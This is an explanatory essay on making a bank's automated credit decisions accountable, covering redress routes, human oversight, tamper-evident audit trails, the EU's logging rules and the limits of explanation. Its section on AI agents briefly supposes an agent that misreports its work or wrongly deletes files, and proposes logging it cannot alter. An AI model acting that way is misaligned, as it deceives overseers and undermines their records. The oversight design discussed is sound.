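Neither law would have done much for Services Australia. Both apply in another country, and both define a critical incident mainly by death, injury or catastrophic risk, so the Medicare breach would probably not have qualified. The developer also reports to a state office, which doesn't guarantee that the affected person or agency hears about the incident. The reporting deadline runs from when the developer learns of the incident, so a developer that monitors badly gets more time.

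Official guidance is unsettled too. In May 2026, NIST held a workshop on incident management with more than 400 participants, and its *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) lists the responsibilities of developers, deployers and users among the matters that still need clarifying.

The bank therefore has to set its own deadlines, including one for detection. It might check a sample of refusals against payslips every week, so that a fault in the income data is unlikely to run for months. Staff who suspect a fault would tell the owner within 24 hours, and the bank would write to affected applicants within 30 days of confirming it. An auditor assesses this by comparing when each past incident began, when somebody noticed it and when the affected people heard. If the bank can't say when an incident began, it doesn't know how long the fault lasted.

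### A route to challenge and redress

Notice is of little use to an applicant who has no way to act on it. Australia's Robodebt scheme had records and an appeal route, yet an unlawful practice continued for years. The agency that ran it, now called Services Australia, is the one that received OpenAI's email.

From 2015 the agency compared the earnings that benefit recipients had reported with their annual income in tax records. When the figures differed and the recipient did not supply payslips or similar proof, the system spread the annual income evenly over 26 fortnights. Someone who earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost the job and claimed benefits for the other half, would have an annual income of A$26,000, or an average of A$1,000 a fortnight. The system would treat this person as having earned A$1,000 in every fortnight on benefits, when they had earned nothing, and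 calculate a debt.

A log of that calculation could be flawless even though the rule itself was wrong. Entitlement depended on what people actually earned in each fortnight, which an average cannot establish. Recipients also had to disprove the debt themselves, sometimes with payslips from jobs they had left years before.

Recipients could appeal to a tribunal, and some won. In 2017 Terry Carney, a tribunal member, ruled in several cases that income averaging alone did not prove a debt. The agency neither appealed nor changed the scheme, and the tribunal did not publish rulings at that level, so other recipients had little chance of hearing about them. The government did not stop relying on averaging alone until November 2019. The Federal Court, in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth* (2021), put the debts unlawfully asserted against about 433,000 people at A$1.763 billion or more. The Royal Commission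 into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) called the scheme "neither fair nor legal".

Carney was a forum with real power, but only over the debt in the case at hand. The bank's panel therefore needs the power to make the owner look for similar cases. An assessor can test this by taking the last ten successful complaints and checking what happened to everyone else to whom the same reason applied.

For the applicant who earned 60,000 and not the recorded 40,000, a working route would run as follows:

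1. The refusal letter names the panel, the deadline for a complaint and the evidence to send.
2. The applicant sends payslips. Someone who took no part in the refusal examines them.
3. The panel sets the refusal aside, and the bank makes a new decision with the right income.
4. The bank corrects the figure wherever it has passed it on, and considers compensation if the refusal cost the applicant money.
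5. The owner finds out how 40,000 got into the file and reopens other refusals with the same fault.

The bank may still refuse the loan after correcting the applicant's income, but the applicant is better off because the bank has now judged the application using the correct income.

A low number of complaints is weak evidence that few applicants have grounds to complain, because they may not know that they can or may expect to lose. The bank can call a sample of refused applicants who did not complain and ask why. Applicants may find it harder to get compensation than a new decision. The European Union had planned an AI Liability Directive to make some claims for damages easier but, as Medsker and Virmani note, has withdrawn the proposal.

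### Whether a recorded approval makes a decision accountable

Many organisations hope to avoid most of these problems by having a person approve each decision. A recorded approval establishes whom to ask, but it protects the applicant only if reviewers notice the system's errors often enough.

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) surveys 41 documents, mostly proposed or enacted laws, that call for such oversight. Some restrict decisions made "solely" by a machine, some insist on human discretion, and some demand "meaningful" oversight without defining it. Green argues that most research shows people cannot reliably do what any of these policies ask. In Green's view, the policies also make matters worse by making flawed systems seem safe and by moving accountability from the leaders who chose the system to front-line staff, an effect very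 close to Elish's crumple zone.

Green cites a field study by Fussey and Murray of live facial recognition in London. Officers judged the system's matches correct three times as often as the matches were actually correct, even though they didn't have to follow the system.

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that the radiologists believed came from an AI system. Some of the suggestions were deliberately wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated about 80% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced group, the figures were 82% and 46%.

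Training may not solve the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) tested 44 doctors who had taken a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases with advice from a language model. One group received advice with planted errors in three of the six cases and scored 73%, compared with 85% for the other group. The study was small, but the doctors were better prepared than most loan officers will be.

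*READY or Not* (2026) cites a meta-analysis of 106 studies in which people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. This comparison is demanding because a reviewer can improve on a weak model and still do worse than an expert would have without it.

Some evidence, however, suggests that people can catch an AI's mistakes. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) studied people who checked requests for default judgments, in which a court rules against a party who has not responded. Without help, they did worse than the AI assistant on every requirement. With its advice, they accepted some wrong recommendations but caught most of its mistakes, and they did better than the assistant alone on most requirements. Green also mentions a child-welfare agency in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff overrode many of the algorithm's errors.

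*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) questions how far the research carries over to real work, since the controlled studies mostly use artificial checking tasks. That criticism is fair, but it applies as much to encouraging results as to discouraging ones. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) treats human oversight as one layer of a larger system for managing risk, which organisations have to design and evaluate deliberately.

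This last reply disagrees with Green less than it seems to, because Green would still allow human review. Under Green's proposal, an agency would first have to justify using the algorithm and show evidence that the proposed oversight works, and the public would then have to review and approve the plan. Public approval makes more sense for a government agency than for a bank, but both need the evidence. Catch rates vary so much between settings that the bank has to measure its own rather than assume it is good.

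A count of overrides doesn't show whether the officers reduce mistakes. Suppose the model refuses 1,000 applications and 100 of those refusals are wrong. The officers correct 60 of the 100, but they also reverse 10% of the 900 sound refusals, which adds 90 new mistakes. Their 150 overrides make them look independent, but the number of wrong decisions has risen from 100 to 130. The two kinds of mistake are not equally bad, since a wrongful refusal hurts the applicant and a wrongful approval mostly costs the bank money (though a borrower who can't repay suffers too). To decide what it will accept, the bank needs to know how often officers correct wrong refusals and how often they reverse sound ones.

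Working conditions affect these rates. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that reviewers know they may override the system, train on cases where it is known to be wrong, and face no career penalty for slowing things down. An officer with a target of 120 files a day does not meet the last condition, even if written policy rules out such penalties.

Reviewers also need to know what their task is. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) describes workshops in which participants who had to oversee an AI system for grading tests mostly regraded the tests themselves. At the bank, this would produce an independent opinion but use up the time the model was meant to save. As a compromise, officers could decide a random sample of applications before seeing the score and review the rest with the score in view.

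If the bank also plants errors among the test files, it can show how reliable an officer's approval is. Suppose an ombudsman asks about the refusal at 0.15, and the bank can show that officers caught 17 of 20 planted errors last quarter and wrongly reversed few sound refusals. The officer's signature is then some evidence that a competent person checked the case. If officers caught only 3, the signature is evidence of little more than that someone pressed a button, and the ombudsman should direct questions to the head of credit risk.

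## Building a record that can be relied on

An ombudsman investigating the refusal at 0.15 depends on records that the bank keeps. Those records may lack the detail the ombudsman needs, or someone may have edited them after the complaint arrived. An audit trail addresses both problems because it is a time-ordered record, protected against unnoticed change, that links technical events to the people who authorised them. The bank's decision log doesn't qualify, because it doesn't show who chose the threshold and an employee with the right password could edit it.

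### What to record at each stage

The aim of the record is traceability, which the computer scientist Joshua Kroll proposed in *Outlining Traceability* (2021) as a way to make accountability concrete in computing. Kroll's version covers how and why people built a system, as well as how it ran. A bank following this approach would start its record while building the system, long before the first applicant.

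*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) lists what to record, from the choice of training data to the handling of incidents. It covers models that produce text, but most of the list also applies to a scoring model. The table adapts the list to the bank.

| Stage | What the bank records | Question it can then answer |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Source, version and permitted uses of the past loan files, and any filtering | Did the data include people who had returned from illness? |
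| Model version | Version number, and the code and data behind it | Which model produced the 0.15? |
| Evaluation | Test results, test data and known limits | What did the bank know about short job tenure before launch? |
| Approval | Who approved what, on which evidence and under what conditions | Who chose 0.5, and why? |
| Deployment settings | Threshold, data sources, extra rules and the time they took effect | What was live on the day of the refusal? |
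| Each input and output | Application number, inputs, score, time and settings in force | Did the model use an income of 40,000? |
| Human overrides | The model's recommendation, the officer's decision and reason, and the time spent on the file | Did the officer depart from the score? |
| Later changes | What changed, who asked for it, new tests and new approval | Does the fault still affect applicants today? |

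These records need shared identifiers. The entry for the score should identify the model version and the deployment, and the entry for the model version should identify its dataset. An investigator can then start with an application number and work back to the approval. Without them, the investigator has to match records by date, which fails if the bank was testing a new version on a tenth of its applicants that day.

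Settings are easy to neglect because changing one rarely feels like a decision. If the bank raises its threshold from 0.5 to 0.55 overnight, an applicant with a score of 0.52 who would have been approved on Monday is refused on Tuesday, even though the model hasn't changed. Language models have many more settings, including the standing instructions in their prompts, the documents they can search and the filters on their output. Ojewale and colleagues ask for enough detail to tell when a change in configuration could plausibly account for a change in outcomes, but not for every minor setting. That is a sensible test for the bank too.

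### Approvals and waivers as entries

Most organisations already record technical events somewhere. Approvals are more likely to sit in meeting notes and email. Ojewale and colleagues put human decisions in the same trail as the technical events, and give them three types of entry:

- An approval authorises something, such as a dataset, a model version or a wider rollout.
- A risk waiver permits a departure from a normal control, for a limited time or scope.
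- An attestation is a person's statement that something is true, for example that a licence covers the training data.

Each entry records the person responsible, their reasons, what the decision covers and a reference to the supporting evidence. It also includes any limits, such as the countries or user groups the decision applies to.

Waivers may be the most revealing entries in the trail. Suppose the bank's rules require the model to be tested on people with short job tenure before launch. The test isn't ready, so the head of credit risk lets the model go live on 1 March without it, for 60 days. In an ordinary log, this launch would look like any other, but a waiver entry shows an auditor which test was missing, who accepted the risk and that the permission ran out on 30 April. If the test is still missing in May, an applicant refused that month has a strong complaint.

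The design also lets a sector add its own rules, such as requiring an approval entry before any high-risk system goes live. Software can enforce that rule, but it can't verify that the person who approved the launch read the test report.

### One trail from many systems

The architecture has three layers. In the capture layer, small programs attached to the tools that train, deploy and run a model send an entry whenever something relevant happens. Staff also record their own decisions through a form or command. The storage layer adds each entry to the end of the trail and makes later edits detectable. The use layer lets auditors filter entries, compare two versions and export evidence. The trail can also record each export, so the organisation knows who looked at what.

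Ojewale and colleagues illustrate the need for an audit trail with an imagined bank whose chatbot answers mortgage questions. A customer follows its advice and later hears from the underwriters that the recommended mortgage was unsuitable. Months afterwards, the bank wants to know which version was running, which prompt it used, whether the customer was part of a pilot and who had approved the rollout. With an audit trail, investigators can look up these facts. Because a sequence of events does not establish causation, they still have to interview staff and study the conversation to find out why the chatbot gave that advice.

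The paper comes with a small open-source library that implements part of the design. A developer can attach it to a common training tool with a few lines of code and use a separate command to record approvals, waivers and attestations. The library shows that the parts it implements can work together, but not that they would work in a bank, since the paper reports no field trial and no measurements of the extra load, which it nevertheless calls modest. The library also leaves confidentiality to whoever installs it. Ojewale and colleagues say researchers still need to study how auditors use such trails and whether having one changes anyone's behaviour. For now, the paper is more useful as a specification than as evidence that audit trails improve accountability.

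### A hash chain in three entries

To make edits detectable, the library uses a hash chain. A hash function turns any piece of data into a short fingerprint. The same data always gives the same fingerprint, and with a good function even a tiny change gives a different one. In a chain, each fingerprint depends on the current entry and on the fingerprint before it:

h(i) = H(h(i-1), e(i))

Here e(i) is the entry at position i, h(i) is its fingerprint and H is the hash function. Real hash functions are too tedious to calculate by hand, so this example uses a toy one that multiplies the previous fingerprint by 37, adds the number in the new entry and keeps the last three digits. The chain starts from 111.

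| Entry | Number | Calculation | Fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. A threshold of 0.50 goes live | 50 | 37 × 111 + 50 = 4,157 | 157 |
| 2. The model scores an application with an income of 40 thousand | 40 | 37 × 157 + 40 = 5,849 | 849 |
| 3. Officer 7 confirms the refusal | 7 | 37 × 849 + 7 = 31,420 | 420 |

Suppose the applicant complains that the true income was 60,000, and an employee changes the 40 in entry 2 to 60 to hide the mistake. Anyone who repeats the calculation for that entry gets 869, but the trail still has 849. If the employee replaces the 849 as well, the mismatch moves to entry 3, where the calculation now gives 160 instead of 420.

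Deleting entry 2 would be detectable too, because entry 3's fingerprint would then be calculated from 157 and change to 816. Swapping two entries or inserting a new one also changes the fingerprints that follow.

But an employee who can write to the whole file can recalculate every fingerprint. A chain with the fingerprints 157, 869 and 160 is consistent, so a checker who sees only that chain will find nothing wrong. The employee could also delete the last entry, because the first two form a valid chain on their own, with no trace of officer 7.

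Someone outside the bank must therefore hold the latest fingerprint. Every evening, the bank can send its latest fingerprint and the number of entries to an outside timestamping service. If it sends 420 and a count of three, the bank must later produce three entries that lead to 420. The forged chain leads to 160, so it doesn't match. The service doesn't need to see any customer files, and the bank shouldn't be able to make it change its copy. The employee can still rewrite anything added since the last fingerprint was sent, so a bank that sends one only once a month leaves up to a month of entries exposed.

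Without an outside copy of the chain, replaying it cannot confirm that nobody has altered or shortened the trail, although Ojewale and colleagues write that it does. The library they describe relies on the chain alone and starts it from a fixed, published value, so anyone who can write to the library's file could rebuild the whole trail. Their design includes digital signatures and external timestamping as stronger options.

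Another weakness of the toy function is that it has only 1,000 possible fingerprints, so an income of 1,040 thousand would also give 849. The library uses SHA-256, a standard hash function with about 10^77 possible fingerprints, far too many for a forger to find a match by trial and error.

Even with an outside copy, a hash chain can't prove that an entry was true when someone wrote it. If the bank recorded 40,000 by mistake, the chain preserves the mistake. The chain also can't prove that the bank recorded every decision, since an omitted entry leaves no gap in the fingerprints. To find missing entries, the bank needs a count from another source. If the post room sent 1,204 refusal letters last month and the trail contains 1,198 refusals, six entries are missing.

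### The EU's logging duties

The EU AI Act's *Article 12* requires high-risk systems to be technically able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. It will apply to credit scoring from December 2027. The logs must support three purposes:

- identifying situations in which the system may present a risk, or may have changed substantially;
- helping the provider monitor the system once it is on the market;
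- helping the deployer monitor the system in operation.

These purposes don't include helping a refused applicant, although the same entries may be useful for that. The Act mostly doesn't specify what the log must contain. It sets a minimum list only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in a crowd: the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result. Article 12 doesn't require a bank to log the name of the officer who confirmed a refusal, and it doesn't mention tampering. A bank could therefore comply with Article 12 by keeping a much more limited record than the table above describes.

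Article 19 requires providers to keep the automatically generated logs under their control for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law, especially data protection law, provides otherwise. Article 26 sets the same minimum for deployers. Financial institutions subject to EU rules on internal governance must keep the logs as part of the documentation that financial services law already requires.

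The bank's duty applies only to logs "under its control", and it may have very few of these if a supplier runs the model on its own servers. This is another reason to settle access to records in the contract.

Six months is also a short time to keep records. Anthropic's staff found its January 2026 incident only in August, after a six-month retention period would have ended. A refused applicant may not suspect a wrong income figure until another lender asks about it a year later. The bank should keep its trail for at least as long as applicants can complain or go to court, and should suspend deletion for any case in dispute.

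### What the draft standards add

Two draft standards add some detail. The European one, EN 18229-1, has been open to comment from national standards bodies such as Germany's DIN since 28 May 2026. It requires the provider to decide how much traceability a system needs, given the harm the system could do. If that harm would be irreversible, the provider must ensure that logs last until someone can identify the harm and attribute it. This is better than a fixed minimum retention period because it accounts for how long a harm can stay hidden.

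Under EN 18229-1, an event can also be an expected change that does not happen. If the bank checks incomes against payslips every week but misses a week, the missed check can have its own entry.

However, the draft defines traceability narrowly for Article 12, as the ability to reconstruct enough from the logs to verify that the system matched the version placed on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. The bank's model could meet both conditions for every refusal without anyone being able to trace the choice of 0.5. Kroll's broader account would cover that choice.

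The international draft, ISO/IEC 24970, *Artificial intelligence* (2025), makes risk the main basis for deciding what to log. A system's documentation must justify its choice of what to log and the accuracy of the timestamps, and must specify what happens when the log fails, for example because its memory is full. For the bank, the safest response is probably to stop scoring, since otherwise the model will refuse people without leaving a record.

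VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), a guide from a German technology association, summarises the draft's clauses on content and access. Logs must cover errors and how the system handled them, including retries and fallbacks. In lending, for example, if a credit bureau doesn't respond and the system fills in an average figure for existing debts, the applicant's score partly reflects other people's finances. Without a log entry for the fallback, that figure would look like any other input. The draft also covers who may read, write or delete logs. It allows third parties access only if they can keep the logs secure and delete them when they no longer need them.

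ISO/IEC acknowledges that developers cannot fully know what is important to log until a system is running. The bank should therefore review its list of entries after launch. A good time to do this is when the first few complaints arrive, because they show what information the trail lacks.

Neither standard was finished by the summer of 2026. In June, Smith's *Two standards, one architecture* (2026) reported that ISO/IEC 24970 had reached its final draft and that EN 18229-1 was at the enquiry stage, when national bodies comment and vote. In July, a Luxembourg government data sheet, Portail Qualité's *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026), still listed both as under development.

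To save time, CEN and CENELEC (2025) have adopted an exceptional procedure that lets some drafts skip the final formal vote after a successful enquiry. Comments from the enquiry are then left for the next version. If EN 18229-1 is published this way, its first edition may contain faults that reviewers have already pointed out. A bank can use the drafts to design its audit trail now, but following them doesn't yet give it a presumption of compliance with the Act.

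### What AI agents add

A scoring model takes one set of inputs and returns one number, but an AI agent may take dozens of steps, using tools such as databases, email and other software. The step that caused harm may come long before the final output.

Suppose the bank uses an agent to check incomes. The applicant earns 5,000 a month, or 60,000 a year, but has uploaded only eight payslips.

| Step | Who acts, and for whom | Action | Result |
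|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Loan officer | Asks the bank's agent to check the applicant's income | The agent may read and update this file for one hour |
| 2 | Bank's agent, for the officer | Sends the payslips to a supplier's agent | The supplier's agent receives eight payslips |
| 3 | Supplier's agent, for the bank's agent | Adds them up | 8 × 5,000 = 40,000, returned as annual income |
| 4 | Bank's agent, for the officer | Writes 40,000 in the loan file | The scoring model uses 40,000 |

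If the bank records only the final result, it has an income of 40,000 but cannot tell how the figure was calculated. A record of every tool call lets the bank trace the figure to step 3, where the supplier's agent treated eight months of pay as a full year's.

The log entry for each tool call should record the tool, what the agent sent, what came back, the agent's version, the permission it used and who granted that permission. It should also identify the earlier step that triggered the call. With that link and an identifier for the whole task, an investigator can reconstruct the order of events even if several agents worked at once and their clocks were out of sync.

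Agents also need their own identities. If the bank's agent logs in with the officer's password, the record will list the officer as the author of a figure they never saw. The agent should not write its own log either. The software that carries out its tool calls can make the entries, so an agent that misreports its work or wrongly deletes files can't change the record of what it did.

Common tools do not yet provide much of this. Many companies connect agents to their data through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a shared standard that replaced incompatible custom connections. Duraphe writes in *The accountability gap in the standard powering enterprise AI agents* that the latest release lets companies control centrally which agents may reach which systems, but that MCP lacks built-in standards for tracing and logging. Since a list of permissions shows only what an agent could have done,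 the bank has to add its own recording at each connection to find out what the agent did, and it can't assume that its supplier records the same things in the same form.

The supplier may also refuse to hand over its logs. Ojewale and colleagues propose a compromise: each organisation keeps its own trail but shares a signed reference to the relevant entry, with a few harmless details such as the version number and a fingerprint. The bank stores this reference next to step 3. If the supplier later shows an auditor the full entry, the auditor can use the fingerprint to check that it is the original. The reference doesn't oblige the supplier to show anything, so the bank still needs a contractual right to the evidence.

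### Privacy, storage and secrecy

A complete trail of loan decisions is also a database of people's incomes and debts, which makes it a target for thieves. Ojewale and colleagues recommend recording details about an event rather than its full content. Sensitive material can stay in a separate store with stricter access, while the trail holds a pointer to it and a digital fingerprint of it.

This arrangement also eases a conflict between hash chains and data protection law. Deleting an entry breaks the chain, but the law may require the bank to delete personal data. If the payslips are in the separate store, the bank can delete them without breaking the chain. Afterwards, nobody can use the trail to prove what the payslips contained, so the bank shouldn't delete them while a complaint is still possible.

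However, a fingerprint can still reveal private data. Someone who has the fingerprint of an income figure alone can calculate the fingerprint of every whole number up to 200,000 and look for a match, which takes a computer less than a second. The bank should combine the income with a long random number before calculating the fingerprint, keep that number in the separate store and delete it along with the payslips.

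Storing logs costs little for a scoring model but more for an agent. Suppose the bank handles 2,000 applications a day. At 5 kilobytes each, the score entries take up less than 4 gigabytes a year. If an agent makes 40 tool calls per application and the bank keeps 50 kilobytes for each call, the total is about 1,460 gigabytes a year. Most banks can still afford to store that much, but no auditor can read it without software that filters the entries and flags unusual ones. Logging can also slow a system down, as ISO/IEC notes.

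The bank needs full records of approvals as well as refusals. To find out whether the model treats people with short job tenure unfairly, the bank has to compare those it refused with those it approved. Keeping only brief records of approvals would save space, but the bank would then lack the details it needs for this comparison.

Ojewale and colleagues warn against letting audit logs legitimise surveillance of workers or users. The time an officer spends on each file helps an auditor spot approvals given without reading, but a manager could use the same figures to punish the officers who read most carefully. The bank could give auditors the individual times and managers only the team averages.

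### How records usually fail

In the scenarios that Ojewale and colleagues describe, the organisation has records, but they are scattered across test reports, configuration files, supplier documents and email threads, and nobody can put them in order. The records also leave out some changes.

Prompt changes are a likely example. Suppose the bank uses a language model to summarise applications for its officers, and an analyst adds an instruction to mention gaps in employment. The model version stays the same, so the analyst sees no need for a test or an approval. Officers then read about career breaks they would not have noticed before. The bank can prevent this by storing prompts as numbered versions and having the system reject any prompt that lacks a version number or an approval entry.

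A supplier can cause a similar problem by updating a model without changing its name. The bank's trail then has the same version label before and after the update, and an investigator will wrongly conclude that nothing changed. The weekly run of 50 invented applications can reveal the update if the bank adds the results to the trail. If the scores were stable until 9 May and different on 16 May, the bank knows to look at applicants scored after 9 May.

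Approvals kept in email can be hard to interpret or find later. A bank's head of credit risk may have replied "fine by me" to a message with three attachments, and two years later nobody can tell which of them the approval covered. The mailbox may also have been deleted when its owner left. If the deployment software requires the number of an approval entry before starting a new version, staff have to record the decision properly before launch, while they still remember what they agreed to.

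## Why a complete record does not say why a model produced an output

Suppose the bank has a full audit trail of every input, score, version, setting and approval. The refused applicant asks why the score was 0.15. The bank can prove what went into the model, what came out and who approved it, which covers what NIST calls "what happened". But it still can't tell the applicant what in the application lowered the score.

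### Two rules that leave the same log

A much simpler model shows the problem. Suppose the bank decides by a single rule, which could be either of these:

- Rule A refuses anyone whose debt payments exceed 45% of income.
- Rule B refuses anyone who lives in certain postcodes.

Last year the bank had 1,000 applicants. 200 lived in the listed postcodes, and all 200 had debt payments above 45% of income. The other 800 were all below 45%. Rules A and B both refuse the 200 and approve the 800, so their logs match line by line, even though rule A is ordinary lending practice and rule B may be unlawful, for instance if the postcodes are a stand-in for ethnicity.

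Adding more applicants to the log doesn't help if they follow the same pattern. Adding columns can make the reason for a refusal harder to identify, because each one is another input the model might have relied on. The log is also consistent with a rule that refuses only people who meet both conditions, and with a rule that refuses anyone who meets either.

Only cases outside the log can separate these rules. Two are enough here:

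| Rule | Listed postcode, debt payments at 30% | Other postcode, debt payments at 50% |
|---|---|---|
| A: debt payments above 45% | Approve | Refuse |
| B: listed postcode | Refuse | Approve |
| Both conditions together | Approve | Approve |
| Either condition | Refuse | Refuse |

In a real log of 200 people from those postcodes, at least one would probably have low debts, and the bank's decision on that person would show whether it was using rule A or rule B. But a scoring model may combine dozens of inputs, many of which rise and fall together. There will always be some pair of rules that give the same result for every past applicant and different results for someone who hasn't applied yet.

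Le Merrer and Trédan (2019), in *The Bouncer Problem*, call a model legitimate only if changing a forbidden feature alone never changes the decision for anyone. A person who is refused sees only one decision and one stated reason, so they can't check this. Testers can find violations by submitting pairs of applicant profiles that differ only in that feature.

### Writing the reason into the record

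The bank could add a field for the reason. This works well if the bank decides by a written rule. Under rule A, the entry could read "debt payments 50%, limit 45%, refused", which would be enough to explain the refusal.

*Brain API* (2026), a design for controlling what AI agents may do, compares an ordinary log, which records whether a checker admitted a request, with a fuller record that includes the alternatives and the choice between them. An auditor could answer two of six questions from the log alone and all six from the fuller record alone. The questions come from the paper itself, so the comparison probably overstates the fuller record's advantage. *Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* (2026) takes a similar approach to matching patients with clinical trials. A logic program derives each decision from explicit conditions and leaves a trace that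 people can inspect and rerun.

A record can contain the reason for an output when that reason is a rule somebody wrote down, but a learned model has no written rule to copy into the record. *Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2017) points out that the source code of a machine-learning system reveals the method of learning but not the rule learned from the data.

For a learned model, the reason field would hold whatever a person or another program put there. *Record Sufficiency* (Brandes, 2026) distinguishes four questions about a decision record: whether it has the right form, whether it is specific enough to use, whether it is true, and whether the decision was right. Automatic checks can settle only the first, so they cannot detect a false record that has the right form. In tests on invented records, a standard format check accepted one whose fields for the rule and its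 limits were empty.

Even people who have to give reasons often leave them out. EU law requires online platforms to issue statements explaining why they restricted content or accounts. Brandes examined 25 of these statements and found that 18 had no free text explaining why the item fell under the rule. The sample is small, and a language model coded the statements, though Brandes checked the coding.

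### Saving the model and running it again

A stronger proposal is to save the model itself. The bank could store the weights (the numbers the model learned in training), the inputs and the random seed (the starting number for generating the computer's random choices), and then recompute any output exactly. The record would contain everything that produced the 0.15, so it seems odd to claim that it leaves out the reason.

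The proposal solves the problem of the two rules. Rule A and rule B are different programs, so a saved copy would show which one the bank was using. But running a saved scoring model on the saved application only reproduces the score of 0.15, which the bank already knew.

The bank can also read the model's weights, but this may not help much. In *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines*, Selbst and Barocas (2018) call a model inscrutable when its rules are so complex, numerous and interdependent that people cannot follow them in practice. A printout of ten thousand multiplications would correctly show how the model reached 0.15, but the applicant could not use it.

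A replay becomes useful when the bank changes one input and keeps the rest the same. For example, it can rerun the refused application with debt payments at 30% of income, or with another postcode. If the applicant lives in a listed postcode, these reruns are the two test cases in the table above, and the bank can run them without waiting for matching applicants. Many explanation methods choose such changes systematically and combine the results. They all require the right model version, settings and inputs, so the bank needs a good record before it can explain a decision.

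The results can still mislead. Under the rule that refuses people who meet either condition, lowering only the debt payments doesn't change the refusal, and neither does changing only the postcode. An auditor might conclude that neither mattered, when each was enough by itself. An auditor who changed only the postcode might clear the bank, even though the same rule refuses people in that postcode who have hardly any debt. More generally, Kroll and colleagues point out that such tests reveal little about untested inputs, even those that differ only slightly from the tested ones.

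Replays can also fail or mislead. Some models keep learning after each decision, so the bank would need the exact weights it used to score the applicant. According to *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), an auditor who replays a language model's decision and gets a different answer may be unable to tell whether random sampling, a new model version or a changed input caused the difference.

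Random choices can also be manipulated. Suppose the bank picks one application in a hundred at random for a full manual review. An employee who wants a friend's file to be picked can try thousands of seeds in a few minutes and keep one that selects it. A later replay with the saved seed will confirm the selection without revealing how the seed was chosen. Kroll and colleagues therefore recommend a seed that the decision-maker cannot control, for example one that combines values from several independent sources.

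### A true explanation of a bad decision

Suppose the tests show that the bank was using rule B. The bank can then explain the refusal truthfully and completely by saying that the applicant lives in a listed postcode, but that explanation may also be an admission of unlawful discrimination.

To justify the refusal, the bank would need evidence about defaults, its own lending policy and the law. It can't find any of these by studying the model more closely.

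The justification still depends on the explanation, because the bank has to defend the ground it used. If it used rule B, it can't defend the refusal by saying that debt payments at 50% of income would also have been a good reason. US courts hold federal agencies to a similar standard. According to Brandes, a court judges an agency's action on the grounds the agency gave when it acted, and the agency may later elaborate on those grounds but not add new ones. That rule doesn't bind a bank, but it is a good reason to write the justification down before anyone complains.

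According to Zerilli in *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*, most research on explaining AI is meant to help people assess whether a decision is justified. Selbst and Barocas argue that people usually rely on intuition to judge a decision from its explanation, and that intuition works only some of the time. In one of their examples, a model had learned that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die. Anyone with some medical knowledge could see that something was wrong. Patients with asthma did better in the data because they monitored their breathing, came to hospital earlier and received faster, more focused treatment.

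If the model had linked survival to skin cancer instead, even an expert might not have known how to judge the link. Selbst and Barocas call a model nonintuitive when people can understand exactly what it does but can't tell whether it makes sense. Much of the value of machine learning comes from patterns nobody would have guessed, so a lender that rejected every strange pattern would lose some good predictions along with the bad.

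The two years in the job pose the opposite problem, because it is too easy to think of a plausible explanation. People who recently changed jobs may be more likely to lose their income, or they may have moved to better jobs. A reviewer who accepts the first explanation because it sounds right has not justified anything.

### The bank's reasons for the model

Selbst and Barocas conclude that methods of explanation "cannot address why decisions happen to be made that way". Finding out why requires asking the people who built and use the model, and much of the answer lies outside the model itself.

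Their main example is credit scoring. A lender that wants to minimise defaults may have its model predict the chance of default, while one that wants to maximise profit may have it predict the expected profit from each applicant. A lender that wants to reach people whom other lenders overlook may need to pay for other kinds of data. An explanation of a single score does not cover why the lender chose its goal, what the model predicts or which data it uses.

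The lender also chooses the cut-off. One lender might automatically refuse anyone whose predicted chance of default is above 50%. A credit union that knows its members might send everyone between 40% and 60% to a loan officer. The first lender would refuse an applicant at 55%, while the credit union would have a loan officer review the application. Both could use the same model and get the same prediction, so explaining the prediction would not account for the difference.

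Some uses of a model are objectionable regardless of what the model contains. A predatory lender could use the same predictions to find reliable borrowers in underserved communities and charge them more than their risk warrants. A regulator could condemn this without examining the model.

Selbst and Barocas want developers to document their choices, including the options they rejected, and they imagine a court case to show what this would add. A credit model uses social media data and rejects Black applicants at a higher rate. In court, the engineer can't explain why social media activity should predict repayment, only that it does. The development records might show that the team tested the model with and without this data and found that the data reduced the racial gap, or that more intuitive inputs predicted just as well but cost too much to collect. The reduced gap seems a better defence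 than the cost, but a court should hear either reason. Neither appears in the model itself.

The weakness of this remedy is that the organisation writes its own documents. Brandes cites a survey by Chappidi and colleagues of 100 practitioners, some of whom described coworkers who adjusted the timing and content of records or falsified them. Such documentation is most useful when someone, such as a court, can question the people who wrote it.

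### Proving consistency without an explanation

An applicant doesn't need an explanation to check whether an organisation made its decisions under an announced set of rules and applied them consistently in every case. Kroll and colleagues call this "procedural regularity" and argue that an organisation can prove it without revealing or explaining its rules.

The method relies on cryptographic commitments, which work like sealed envelopes. A commitment is a short code that fixes the contents of a file without revealing them. The bank keeps a key that lets someone check later that the file is the original. At the bank, the method could work like this:

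1. Before the first application arrives, the bank publishes a commitment to its model and threshold.
2. For each application, it publishes one commitment to the inputs and another to the decision.
3. It adds a zero-knowledge proof, a mathematical proof that the committed model and threshold, applied to the committed inputs, give the committed decision. The proof discloses none of the three.
4. If the applicant complains, a court or ombudsman can order the bank to reveal the contents and check them against the commitments.

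The applicant then knows that the bank did not invent a special rule for this case or swap the model after the complaint. Publishing the model would prove less, because people could still doubt that the bank had used the published version on them. With some proofs, a bank could also show that the score would have been the same if the applicant's gender or postcode had been different, while keeping the rest of the model secret.

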